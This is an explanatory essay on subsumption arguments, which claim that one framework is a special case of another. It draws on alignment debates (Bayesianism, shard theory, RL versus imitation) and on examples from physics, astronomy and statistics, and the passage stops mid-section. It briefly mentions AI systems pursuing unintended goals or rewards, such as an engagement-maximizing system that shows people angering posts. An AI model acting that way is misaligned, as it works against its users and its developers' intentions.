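# Subsumption arguments in alignment debates and when they settle disagreements

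## What a subsumption argument is

A subsumption argument is a move in a dispute between two frameworks, a framework being a set of concepts and claims for describing some subject. One side points out that the other side's framework is a special case of its own, and concludes that the other side is mistaken, has added nothing, or agreed all along without noticing. Such arguments turn up in statistics and economics, and they recur in writing on AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. (If a company trains a system to maximize the time people spend on a website, and the system learns to show them posts that make them angry, the system is misaligned.)

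A 2024 exchange between Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, shows the form. Ngo had published an essay against Bayesianism, the view that an ideal reasoner assigns a probability to every claim and revises those probabilities by one fixed rule as evidence comes in. He called it a special case of epistemology, the theory of knowledge, that applies when the relevant hypotheses have already been identified and exactly one of them is exactly true. Wentworth replied in the comments that a Bayesian could handle most of Ngo's problem cases within the Bayesian framework. For instance, Ngo had cited vague words as a difficulty, and Wentworth treated the meaning of a vague word as another unknown to assign probabilities to. Each had therefore fitted the other's framework into his own. Wentworth granted that Bayesianism by itself offers almost no help in solving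 the problems Ngo had raised, but denied that it was an obstacle to solving them. About a year later, Ngo wrote that the exchange had not changed his mind much.

The fixed rule is Bayes' rule. It gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after someone has seen evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one ordinary and one with heads on both sides, and Anna takes one without looking. Her *prior*, or starting probability, that she took the two-headed coin is 1/2. She tosses the coin and sees heads. The two-headed coin always lands heads and the ordinary one does half the time, so her new probability is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. A second head would bring it to 4/5.

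### From the claim to the argument

A *subsumption claim* is the claim that one framework is a special case of another, wider one. A *subsumption argument* goes from that claim to the conclusion that people who hold the narrower framework are wrong, redundant or already in agreement with the other side. Anyone with enough mathematics can often check the claim on paper, but the conclusion needs at least one more premise, which people tend to leave unstated.

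An example from *Beautiful Probability*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI risk, shows the gap clearly. Linear regression fits a straight line to data by minimising the total squared error. Yudkowsky points out that a Bayesian would get the same line as a best single estimate, given a prior that favours no line over another and an assumption that errors follow a bell curve. Statisticians often add a penalty for large coefficients because this works better in practice. To the Bayesian, the penalty corresponds to a bell-curve prior over the coefficients.

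Suppose a statistician accepts this translation of her method into Bayesian terms. Her method still produces the same line, and the translation alone gives her no reason to think the line is wrong. It doesn't make her method redundant either, because she may have a fast formula for the line and no idea what prior she would have chosen. Nor has she agreed to reason with priors from now on. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that any approximation works to the extent that it comes close to the ideal Bayesian calculation, and fails to the extent that it departs from it. Someone could accept the translation and still dispute that claim.

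Being a special case is not a defect in itself. Every square is a rectangle, but squares are the only rectangles whose diagonals cross at right angles. Someone who studies only rectangles in general will miss this.

### Moves that resemble it

Yudkowsky's essay is also useful for contrast, because he makes several arguments that are not subsumption arguments before he gets to the regression example.

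One of Yudkowsky's arguments is a counterexample from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Two medical researchers each treat 100 patients and record 70 cures. One had planned to stop at 100 patients whatever happened, while the other had planned to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%. Traditional significance tests take the stopping plan into account, so they may count one result as significant and the other as not. Yudkowsky regards this as an error, since the data are identical. He is arguing here that the rival method gets a case wrong, whereas in the regression example he accepts the rival method's answer and explains it in Bayesian terms.

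He also compares exact Bayesian calculation with a Carnot engine, the ideal engine of thermodynamics. No engine running between the same two heat reservoirs can be more efficient, but a Carnot engine can't be used in practice. This is an analogy, since statistical methods are not engines, and a reader who accepts the thermodynamics still has to ask whether statistics works the same way. A true subsumption claim gives a stronger guarantee, because whatever holds for every case of the wider framework also holds for the narrower one.

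Yudkowsky also uses the example of a Boeing 747, which consists of atoms even though no engineer can compute its aerodynamics atom by atom. This example relies on reduction, the explanation of a whole through its smaller parts. A subsumption claim instead asserts that one thing is a special kind of another, as a 747 is a special kind of aircraft but not a special kind of atom.

Retreating to a weaker claim also differs from subsumption, because it means narrowing a claim to what one can defend rather than stretching a framework to include an opponent's. Ngo did this honestly. After readers commented on an earlier essay, he added a word to its title, making it *Against strong bayesianism*, and explained at the top that he was criticizing Bayesianism as an ideal of rationality that should shape how people think about less capable agents. He was not objecting to Bayesian statistics. People probably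 confuse retreat with subsumption because the two can work together. Someone who has made a bold claim about how minds work can fall back on "well, you can always describe it in my terms" when challenged, then return to the bold claim once the challenge has passed.

### Three debates

**Bayesian reasoning and complexity thinking.** Complexity thinking explains a system through interaction, feedback, varied agents and dependence on history. For example, drivers who avoid yesterday's traffic jam may create a new one on the side roads, and they will adjust again tomorrow. The economist W. Brian Arthur, a leading advocate, contrasts the approach with neoclassical economics in *Foundations of Complexity Economics* (2021). In neoclassical economics, agents optimize within a well-defined problem and their behaviour is consistent with the overall outcome. In Arthur's account, agents are diverse,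 the situation is ill-defined, and people explore and try to make sense of it.

Each side claims that its framework is the more general one. A strong Bayesian says that whatever complexity researchers do well works because it approximates Bayesian updating. Arthur (2013), by contrast, in *Complexity Economics*, calls equilibrium economics a special case of the complexity approach, which he describes as "economics done in a more general way". Equilibrium economics is not Bayesianism as such, but the well-defined problem Arthur assigns to it resembles the tidy setting to which Ngo confines Bayesian reasoning.

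In practice, this affects how far theorems about an ideal reasoner can guide people who deal with real AI systems. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, takes the complexity side, arguing that any agent with general intelligence will be a complex adaptive system and that a universally aligned one is no more realistic than a universally aligned human being. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025) applies the complexity view to regulation, proposing early intervention that can scale up, institutions that adapt, and risk thresholds that trigger a timely response.

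**Utility maximization and shard-like values.** A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose a walker rates staying dry while carrying an umbrella at 7, staying dry without one at 10, and getting soaked at 0. If the chance of rain is 40%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is less than 7, so the walker should take it. If the chance is 20%, the expected utility of leaving it rises to 8, so the walker should leave it at home. Holden Karnofsky's essay *The Bayesian mindset* describes a large academic literature behind the intuition that maximizing expected utility is the most fundamentally correct way to decide.

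Proponents of shard theory think instead that learning leaves an agent with many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each active in certain contexts. For example, a person may want pastry badly outside a bakery and not think of it again all day. Defenders of the utility picture answer that different influences at different times can still add up to the behaviour of an expected utility maximizer, or that an agent made of shards will become one as it resolves its internal conflicts. Some shard theorists accept much of this but hold that the shards come first, and that a utility function is a tool the agent may then build for itself.

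In his introduction to an interview with the shard theorist Quintin Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan raised the practical question of whether superhuman AI will look like ruthless, coherent optimization or like a mishmash of desires that come and go with the context. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) similarly asked whether AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. They tried to measure the difference by splitting the errors of advanced models into a systematic part and a random part. The answer matters for safety work because a system that consistently works towards the wrong end calls for different precautions than an erratic one.

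**Reinforcement learning and imitation.** A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy. Given the text "The capital of France is", it might assign a 95% probability to "Paris" as the next word and divide the remaining 5% among other words. It writes a longer answer by repeating this step.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) changes a policy by means of a score, the reward. Ask a model for 17 + 25, let it produce several answers, give 1 to each answer of 42 and 0 to the others, and adjust the model so that the rewarded answers become more likely. In *imitation learning* the model gets an example to copy. A person writes out a solution ending in 42, and training makes each piece of that text more probable. When developers do this to a finished language model with a set of good answers, they call it supervised fine-tuning.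 *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) gives the two objectives side by side. Written for a single prompt $x$, with $\pi$ for the policy, $R$ for the reward and $y^*$ for the demonstrated answer, they are:

$$\text{RL: maximize } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] \qquad\qquad \text{imitation: minimize } -\log \pi(y^* \mid x)$$

The RL objective is the average reward over answers $y$ that the model produces, while the imitation objective depends only on the probability the model gives to somebody else's answer.

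*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) claims that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of RL. In this interpretation, the reward is 1 if the model reproduces the expert's answer exactly and 0 otherwise, and training gives extra weight to expert answers to which the model assigns low probability. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes the same claim with the details arranged differently. *GFT* uses the claim to diagnose two faults in supervised fine-tuning, a reward too sparse to teach much and weights on improbable answers that can grow out of control, and it designs a repair for each.

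*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues in the opposite direction. When developers fine-tune a language model by RL, they usually add a KL penalty, which discourages outputs far from those of the original model. The paper proves that RL with this penalty is equivalent to a form of approximate Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. It adds that ordinary supervised training belongs to the same wider family of methods, all of which bring a model's output distribution closer to a target. It concludes that RL is not an adequate framework for fine-tuning language models and that "calling it RL is just a redescription".

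This is a complete subsumption argument, including the step that others leave out. The paper argues that RL without the penalty drives a model towards a handful of high-scoring texts, while methods from the wider family that do not count as RL work well, so the penalty must be what makes RL with the penalty work. This conclusion depends on those observations as much as on the proof.

The choice of framework affects where developers look when training goes wrong and what people should fear from the finished system. Much of the worry about RL is that a model will learn to pursue reward in ways its developers did not want. If imitation is RL with an unusual reward, that worry might seem to extend to a model that has only learned to copy human text.

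## Five different relations called "special case"

Whether a worry about RL extends to imitation depends on what "imitation is a special case of RL" means. People use "special case" for at least five relations: redescription, restriction, limiting case, approximation and development. Each requires different evidence and supports different conclusions. The clearest examples come from geometry and physics, where readers can check the claims by calculation.

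### Redescription

A *redescription* rewrites every statement of one framework in the vocabulary of another without changing any prediction. In a famous example from ancient astronomy, Ptolemy described a planet as moving around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger circle, the deferent. An astronomer could add more circles, each carried by the one before.

Historians often wrote as though this technique was too weak for its job. The philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson, in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960), showed that it was extremely powerful. He wrote the planet's position at time $t$ as a complex number $z(t)$, so that each steady circular motion becomes one term in a sum:

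$$z(t) = a_1 e^{i k_1 t} + a_2 e^{i k_2 t} + \dots + a_n e^{i k_n t}$$

The size of each $a$ is the radius of a circle, and each $k$ gives the circle's speed and direction of turning. Hanson's theorem covers any repeating orbit that forms a continuous curve of finite length. For any margin of error, however small, some finite number of circles will keep the planet within that distance of its correct position at all times.

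The orbit can even be a square that the planet travels around at constant speed. If the distance from the centre to a corner is 1, the main circle has a radius of 0.81. It carries a second circle 1/9 its size, which turns three times as fast in the opposite direction. The third circle is 1/25 the size of the main one and turns five times as fast in the original direction, and the fourth is 1/49 the size and turns seven times as fast in reverse. These four circles already keep the planet within about 0.05 of its correct position.

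Only an orbit that circles can't trace would refute the claim that they can trace any orbit. An example would be the path of a planet that vanished from one place and reappeared in another, because a finite sum of circular motions never jumps. Real planets don't do this. Carman (2010), in *La refutabilidad del sistema de epiciclos y deferentes de Ptolomeo*, points out that no observation could refute the bare statement that some set of circles fits each planet. An astronomer who fails to find a fit can always assume that he hasn't found the right combination yet. In Carman's view, Ptolemy's theory becomes refutable only when combined with physical claims, such as the claim that there is no empty space.

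According to *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985), fairly simple extensions of the circular models, some with one or two extra epicycles, could also have matched the observations of Tycho Brahe, the most precise astronomer before the telescope. The case for Kepler's ellipses therefore had to rest on more than fitting the planets' positions.

### Restriction

A *restriction* produces the narrower framework by fixing a parameter of the wider one or adding an assumption to it. An ellipse centred on the origin satisfies the equation

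$$\frac{x^2}{a^2} + \frac{y^2}{b^2} = 1$$

where $a$ and $b$ are half the lengths of its two axes. Set both equal to $r$, and the equation becomes $x^2 + y^2 = r^2$, which describes a circle. The formula for the area, $\pi ab$, becomes $\pi r^2$.

Every circle is an ellipse, so anything true of all ellipses is true of circles, and a single circle that was an exception would refute a claim about all ellipses. But what is true of all circles may not be true of other ellipses. The circumference of a circle is $2\pi r$, while no comparably simple formula gives the exact perimeter of every ellipse, which requires an integral or an infinite series. Treating circles only as ellipses would therefore make their circumference harder to calculate.

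Some restriction claims look right but are false. No choice of $a$ and $b$ turns an ellipse into a parabola, the path of a thrown ball, because every ellipse is a closed curve and a parabola is not. A parabola does look like one end of a very long ellipse, and it is the limiting shape when one end of the ellipse and the nearer focus stay fixed while the other end moves away without bound.

### Limiting case

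The parabola is a *limiting case* of the ellipse, meaning that it appears as some quantity in the wider framework goes to zero or infinity. A limiting case guarantees less than a restriction does, because a property shared by every member of a family can disappear in the limit. For example, every ellipse is a closed curve, but the parabola is not.

The best-known limiting case in physics is Newtonian mechanics, which physicists recover from Einstein's special relativity at low speeds. Newton's formula for the momentum of a body with mass $m$ and speed $v$ is $mv$. In relativity it is $\gamma mv$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $\gamma$ is a correction factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* gives the factor and its expansion, which take this form if $\beta$ stands for $v/c$:

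$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta^2}} = 1 + \frac{\beta^2}{2} + \frac{3\beta^4}{8} + \frac{5\beta^6}{16} + \dots$$

The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 km per second, roughly one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. The square of that ratio is one hundred-millionth, so $\gamma$ is about 1.000000005, and Newton's formula is off by about 5 parts in a billion. At 0.9 of the speed of light, $\gamma$ is $1/\sqrt{0.19}$, or about 2.29, and Newton's formula gives less than half the correct momentum. The four terms above add up to only 1.82 at that speed, so small corrections don't help much.

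Batterman (2016), in *Notes to Intertheory Relations in Physics*, advises taking the limit in $(v/c)^2$ rather than $v$, because the ratio has no units. A speed of 30 might be slow or fast depending on whether the unit is metres or kilometres per second.

A claim of this kind is false if the answers in the wider framework don't approach those in the narrower one. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the problem with a piece of algebra:

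$$\varepsilon x^2 + x - 9 = 0$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the two solutions are about 8.3 and −108. When it is 0.001, they are about 8.9 and −1,009. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, one solution approaches 9 and the other goes to minus infinity, and when $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero, only 9 is left. Physicists call this a singular limit. The entry lists the relationship between quantum and classical mechanics as a leading example.

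Mathematicians usually define limits for functions, so *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) asks what it could mean to take the limit of a theory. The momentum example involves the limit of one quantity. Anyone who says a whole theory is a limiting case of another has to show that the limit also holds for its other quantities and laws.

### Kuhn's objection

The physicist Matt Strassler (2012) writes that Einstein's equations would have conflicted with the real world if they hadn't contained Newton's as a special case, because engineers had already built machines with Newton's equations. He adds that physicists kept and extended the mathematical core but replaced important parts of the concepts around it.

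In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn bases an objection on this replacement of concepts. He describes an opponent who reasons that no theory can conflict with one of its special cases, so Einstein can't have shown that Newton was wrong. On this view, only Newtonians who claimed perfect accuracy at every speed made a mistake. Kuhn replies that this argument would protect any theory that competent scientists had ever used. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and their theory made sense of many facts. If they had claimed nothing beyond those facts, nobody could have refuted the phlogiston theory either.

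Kuhn also attacks the derivation of Newton's laws from relativity. Adding the assumption that $(v/c)^2$ is very small to the laws of relativity gives equations that look like Newton's, but their symbols still stand for Einstein's space, time and mass. Einstein's mass, for example, can turn into energy, while Newton's is conserved. Kuhn concludes that these are not Newton's laws unless someone reinterprets Newton's terms in a way that was impossible before Einstein. He grants that people can always view an outdated theory as a special case of its successor, but "it must be transformed for the purpose".

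Philosophers have disputed Kuhn's example. Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, argues that "mass" refers to the same thing in both theories. In relativity, a body's mass is the same for every observer and at every speed, while its energy and momentum depend on the observer. Yang (2021), in *Do Kuhn's Cases of the Theory-Change from Newtonian to Einsteinian Physics...*, also finds that the example doesn't support Kuhn.

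Rivadulla has a good answer to anyone who thinks that a body's mass grows with its speed, but Kuhn's contrast was about conservation, and that difference remains. When a uranium nucleus splits, the masses of the pieces add up to about a thousandth less than the mass at the start. Rivadulla holds that Einstein discovered new properties of the same quantities Newton described. If so, Newton was wrong about the mass he described, which is different from being right within limits.

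### Two kinds of reduction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Nickles distinguished two kinds of reduction in 1973. In one, a theory explains another theory that describes the same phenomena at a different level, as the physics of molecules explains the behaviour of gases. In the other, people recover an older theory from its successor by taking limits or making approximations. This shows why the older theory succeeded and when people can still use it. It does not require every word to keep its meaning, so the distinction answers much of Kuhn's objection.

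Kuhn's argument therefore counts against the claim that Newton's theory, with its original meaning, is part of Einstein's, but not against the limiting result. He accepts that result, saying that the derivation explains why Newton's laws seemed to work and justifies a driver in acting as if the universe were Newtonian.

Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of explanatory reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961), with two formal conditions. *Connectability* requires an assumption that links any term found only in the narrower theory to terms in the wider one. *Derivability* requires the laws of the narrower theory to follow logically from the wider theory once those links are in place.

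His main example is the law that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas. If $N$ molecules with average kinetic energy $\bar{E}$ bounce around in a volume $V$, mechanics and some statistics give the pressure $p$:

$$pV = \tfrac{2}{3} N \bar{E}$$

Temperature does not appear in this equation, so a physicist has to add the assumption that $\bar{E} = \tfrac{3}{2} kT$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a constant. The gas law, $pV = NkT$, then follows.

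Nagel considers the suggestion that physicists could skip this step by defining temperature as molecular energy. He answers that they would then derive a sentence that looks like the gas law but means something different. To reach the original law, they would still need the hypothesis that temperature in the old sense goes together with temperature in the new one. Nagel concludes that a reduction needs this hypothesis as a premise, whereas Kuhn, who published a similar complaint about mass a year later, treats the change of meaning as a reason to call the derivation spurious.

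Nagel's logical conditions were too strict for some of his own examples. Galileo held that a body falling near the Earth's surface accelerates at a constant rate. Newton's theory implies that the acceleration increases slightly as the body falls, by about 3 parts in 100,000 over a drop of 100 metres. The two strictly contradict each other, so only a close approximation of Galileo's law can be derived from Newton's theory. Nagel later accepted approximations as part of a reduction.

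Nagel saw that the conditions are also too easy to meet, because anyone can derive a law from premises chosen for the purpose. He therefore wanted the premises to have independent support and to lead to new or better laws. The molecular theory of gases passed this test. Once physicists allowed for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, they could derive van der Waals' law, which describes real gases better than the ideal gas law.

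### Approximation

An *approximation claim* asserts that a method works to the extent that it comes close to an ideal method. Heat engines are a case where physicists can prove it. An engine takes heat $Q$ from a source at temperature $T_h$, turns some of it into work $W$, and gives off the rest at a lower temperature $T_c$. The work is

$$W = Q\left(1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}\right) - T_c S$$

where $S$ is the entropy that the engine generates, a measure of irreversible losses from friction, leaking heat and so on. It is never negative. In a Carnot engine, the ideal one, it is zero. With a source at 800 kelvin and surroundings at 300, a Carnot engine turns 62.5% of the heat into work. If two real engines take in the same heat at those temperatures, the one that generates less entropy will always do more work. An engine that did otherwise would refute the claim, and much of thermodynamics with it.

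The proof depends on a measure of distance from the ideal and an equation relating that distance to performance. Yudkowsky's comparison of exact Bayesian calculation with a Carnot engine would need statistical versions of both to be as strong an argument.

The claim also depends on what "works" means. Nagel lists "infinitely slow volume expansions" among the idealizations in descriptions of Carnot's cycle. An engine with such expansions would take forever to complete one cycle, so it would deliver no power. In a common textbook model, where the flow of heat limits the engine's speed, power is greatest at an efficiency of $1 - \sqrt{T_c/T_h}$, or about 39% at the temperatures above. Past that point, bringing the engine closer to the ideal reduces its power. This may suit someone who wants to save fuel, but not someone who needs to get a truck up a hill.

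### Development

A *development claim* is a forecast that systems of one kind will turn into systems of another kind. Unlike a translation, it needs a mechanism, a set of conditions and a rough timescale.

Many salamanders hatch in water as larvae with gills, then lose the gills and live on land as adults. A biologist who had seen only these species might predict that all salamander larvae will do the same. That prediction would be wrong about the axolotl, a salamander that normally keeps its gills and breeds in the water. An axolotl given thyroid hormone, however, can lose its gills and move onto land. The biologist could not have deduced any of these facts from a definition of "larva".

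Even a correct prediction that something will change doesn't alter what is true of it now. A larva that will leave the water next month still needs water today. The claim that agents made of shards turn into utility maximizers is also a claim about development, so it requires evidence about how such agents change.

### When each framework can express the other

*Mutual subsumption* occurs when each of two frameworks can express the other. A small example comes from Ptolemy, who could account for a planet's uneven motion with either an epicycle or a circle not centred on the Earth. Hanson quotes Ptolemy's conclusion that "the hypotheses are interchangeable".

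Computer science has a much more general example. A Turing machine, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. The lambda calculus, which the logician Alonzo Church invented, has no tape. Everything in it is a function, and it computes by substituting one expression into another. Even numbers are functions. The number 2 takes a function $f$ and applies it twice:

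$$2 = \lambda f.\,\lambda x.\, f(f(x))$$

The number 3 applies $f$ three times. To add them, apply $f$ three times and then twice more, which makes 5.

A Turing machine can run the lambda calculus by storing an expression on its tape as a string of symbols and following rules for substitution. The lambda calculus can simulate a Turing machine by representing the two halves of the tape as lists and the table of rules as a function, then applying that function repeatedly until the machine would stop. In 1937, Turing published a proof that the two systems can compute exactly the same functions of whole numbers. A single function that only one of them could compute would have disproved the equivalence.

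A supporter of either system can therefore call the other a special case. If that made a framework superior, each would be superior to the other. Their equal power also doesn't determine which one to use. Turing machines are convenient for studying how much time and memory a problem requires, because their steps and squares of tape are easy to count, but writing a payroll program as a Turing machine's table of rules would be very tedious. The lambda calculus influenced programming languages such as Lisp and Haskell, in which people build large programs by combining small functions.

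### Proving one relation and concluding another

Because people use one phrase for all these relations, a speaker can prove an easy one and then draw a conclusion that requires a harder one. Suppose Paul shows that two circular motions in opposite directions can trace any ellipse. This is a redescription. If he adds that Kepler's ellipses succeeded because they came close to the correct arrangement of circles, he is making an approximation claim, and he would have to show that theories of planetary motion do better the closer they come to that arrangement.

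Confusing a limiting case with a restriction can produce a false conclusion from true premises. In relativity, no body can be accelerated past the speed of light. Newtonian mechanics is a special case of relativity, but it has no speed limit. It is a limiting case, and the speed limit disappears in the limit, much as an ellipse stops being closed when it becomes a parabola. Someone who mistook Newtonian mechanics for a restriction of relativity would wrongly conclude that it has the same speed limit.

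A redescription can also be mistaken for a prediction. Someone could describe every axolotl as a land salamander whose transformation is delayed. This description would fit both an axolotl that transformed tomorrow and one that lived for fifteen years and died with its gills, so it doesn't predict whether an axolotl will transform.

The same shift can happen in debates about AI. Yudkowsky's regression example establishes a restriction, not his approximation claim. Someone who shows that a particular reward turns the RL objective into the imitation objective has also established a restriction. If they then conclude that a model trained to copy text will come to pursue reward, they are making a forecast and need evidence about what such models learn.

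## How to tell whether a wider framework rules anything out

Nothing an axolotl does could contradict the claim that it is a delayed land salamander, and the philosopher Karl Popper counted this against a theory. He held that a theory is informative about the world only if some possible observation would contradict it, and that the more it rules out, the more informative it is. A framework's *content* is what it rules out, so a framework compatible with every observation has none. For example, "This larva will lose its gills by the end of June" rules out the larva still having gills in July, but no observation could contradict "This larva will lose its gills unless it dies first."

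When one framework is a restriction of another, the narrower one has more content in Popper's sense, because it rules out more. For example, the claim that planets move in circles is a restriction of the claim that they move in ellipses. Every circle is an ellipse, so any orbit that refutes the second claim also refutes the first, while a long, thin ellipse refutes only the first. Someone who proves that an opponent's framework is a restriction of his own has therefore also proved that his own rules out less. The wider framework can still be better, as it is here, since planets don't move in circles. But he needs some evidence that the additional possibilities are worth allowing.

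Popper's comparison works only when one theory forbids everything that another forbids. Einsiedler (2026) points out in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that this leaves many pairs of theories unranked. For example, two theories of gambling may each forbid something that the other allows. To compare them, people need a numerical measure of content.

### Theorems, principles and protected claims

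People use the word "unfalsifiable" for theorems, for principles that guide model building, and for factual claims that somebody has protected from refutation by any result. Being unfalsifiable is necessarily a flaw only in the last of these.

Hanson's result that combinations of circles can trace any continuous repeating orbit is a theorem, and so is the result that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Being unfalsifiable is not a flaw in a theorem, but we can't learn from these two how the planets actually move or what an agent will do.

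A research principle is a recipe for building models. In physics, the principle of least action starts from a formula called a Lagrangian, which for a thrown ball is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy. Adding this quantity up over the whole flight gives the action, and the ball follows the path with the smallest action (strictly, a path where any slight change leaves the action almost unchanged). If an iron ball curves sideways, the physicist concludes that the model failed because its Lagrangian left out a magnet, then writes a new Lagrangian and keeps the principle.

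*Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) invents a rival to the principle of least action, called the Principle of Prime Action, which says that the action is always a prime number. For any path, someone could construct a formula that makes the action prime. The rival is useless but no less falsifiable than least action, so physicists must prefer least action for other reasons. The essay suggests that least action leads to simple formulas and that it helped people discover things they would have struggled to find otherwise, such as Noether's theorem, which links conservation laws to symmetries. The essay also asks whether a principle's conditions hold for the systems people want to study, which they can check.

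The protected claim looks like a statement about the world, but its defenders reinterpret it after each result. Simply Psychology's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the psychologist Alfred Adler's followers, who could explain any act as compensation for feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue.

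A critic can usually tell which of these applies by asking, before the result is in, what would count against the claim. A mathematician will answer "nothing" and give a proof. A physicist who relies on least action will also answer "nothing", but can name particular models that might fail. The Adlerian has neither a proof nor a model that might fail. Critics sometimes say that arguments about AI risk have the same fault.

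### A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias

A coin shows how to measure the cost of a wider framework. Suppose Anna tosses a coin 100 times and compares two models. In the narrower model the coin is fair. In the wider one it lands heads with some unknown probability $p$, and every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The narrower model is a restriction of the wider one, with $p$ fixed at 1/2. The probabilities of getting exactly $k$ heads are:

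$$P(k \mid \text{fair}) = \binom{100}{k}\frac{1}{2^{100}} \qquad\qquad P(k \mid \text{unknown}) = \int_0^1 \binom{100}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{100-k}\,dp = \frac{1}{101}$$

The integral averages over all possible biases and has the same value for every $k$. We can see why without calculus by imagining a computer that picks a random number between 0 and 1 as the bias. For each of the 100 tosses, it picks another random number, which counts as heads if it is smaller than the bias. The bias is equally likely to have any rank among these 101 numbers, from smallest to largest, so every count of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

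| Heads in 100 tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Best single bias, chosen afterwards | Which model the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.96% | 0.99% | 7.96% | Fair coin, by about 8 to 1 |
| 60 | 1.08% | 0.99% | 8.12% | Nearly level |
| 70 | 0.0023% | 0.99% | 8.68% | Unknown bias, by about 430 to 1 |

If Anna may choose the bias after seeing the tosses, the wider model never fits worse than the fair coin, and at 60 heads it fits more than seven times better. If she must instead set the wider model's probabilities before the tosses, the two models are almost level at 60 heads. The wider model then has to spread its probability over all 101 possible counts, which makes the observed count eight or nine times less probable than under the best single bias. At 70 heads, the result is so improbable under the fair coin that the wider model is still well ahead.

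The fair-coin model also gives every outcome some probability, even 100 heads in a row (about 1 in $10^{30}$), so for models like these, "ruling out" means giving a very low probability. The fair-coin model gives 40 to 60 heads a probability of about 96%, while the wider model gives that range about 21%.

This test is itself Bayesian, because it compares the models by the probability each one gave to the data and needs a prior over the biases. The result depends heavily on that prior. If the wider model allowed only biases between 0.4 and 0.6, all equally likely, 60 heads would favour it over the fair coin by a little more than 2 to 1. Someone who doubts strong Bayesianism could reasonably refuse to settle the dispute with this calculation.

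### Measures that don't need a prior

Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*, studied a simpler score, which he had helped to introduce for experiments in game theory. It applies to any theory that picks out a set of outcomes and predicts that the result will be one of them:

$$m = r - a$$

Selten defines $r$ as the hit rate, the proportion of predictions that come true, and $a$ as the area, the proportion of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. A theory that allows everything is always right, so its score, $r - a$, is 1 − 1 = 0. Picking the set of allowed outcomes at random also scores 0 on average.

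Suppose Anna uses the fair-coin model to predict that 100 tosses will give between 40 and 60 heads. This prediction allows 21 of the 101 possible counts, an area of 0.21. If she tosses each of 20 coins 100 times and 19 give counts in that range, the score is 0.95 − 0.21 = 0.74.

But the score depends on how she counts the outcomes. If she counts each sequence of heads and tails as a separate outcome, about 96% of the outcomes for 100 tosses contain between 40 and 60 heads, and the same prediction about the same coins scores slightly below zero. Selten's measure doesn't require a prior, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes to treat as equal in size, and that decision can matter just as much as the choice of a prior.

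People also often don't know exactly which outcomes a model allows. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, address this by fitting models to made-up data. In one test, they used a three-parameter version of cumulative prospect theory, a popular model of how people value gambles. They took 50 gambles from an earlier experiment and generated random prices for them, requiring only that a clearly better gamble get a higher price. The model fitted the prices people actually gave almost as well as any model could, but it also fitted the random prices quite well, so its success with real people is less impressive than it looks.

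They ran a similar test, using 466 games, on a model of how people play simple games for the first time. The model fitted most of the made-up behaviour badly and the real behaviour much better, so it had captured something specific about people. Counting adjustable numbers would have been a poor guide to flexibility, because prospect theory was very flexible with only three.

Einsiedler objects that researchers usually combine a theory's formula with expectations about its adjustable numbers, based on earlier studies. In her tests of three theories of gambling, the formulas alone excluded little conceivable behaviour, but the values that researchers expected excluded most of what was left. With those expected values and no fitting to the new data, prospect theory kept 66% of the predictive success of its fitted version, while a competing theory, disappointment aversion, kept only 3%.

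She also proves that, on her measure, a wider formula can never be more restrictive than a narrower one it contains. If the wider theory is more restrictive overall, the extra restriction must come from the expected values. This gives defenders of a wide framework a decent reply to the charge that it rules nothing out. A strong Bayesian can say that the content lies in the priors, as long as he states them before he sees the data.

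### Heuristics as Bayesian inference

In a cognitive science debate about heuristics, which are simple rules for making decisions, a subsumption claim led to a result that could have turned out otherwise. Suppose Paul has to guess which of two houses will sell for more, knowing their floor areas, ages and garden sizes. If he uses *tallying*, he counts how many of these cues favour each house and picks the house with more. If he uses *take-the-best*, he uses only the most reliable cue on which the houses differ. Linear regression would instead weight each cue, taking into account that larger houses tend to have larger gardens.

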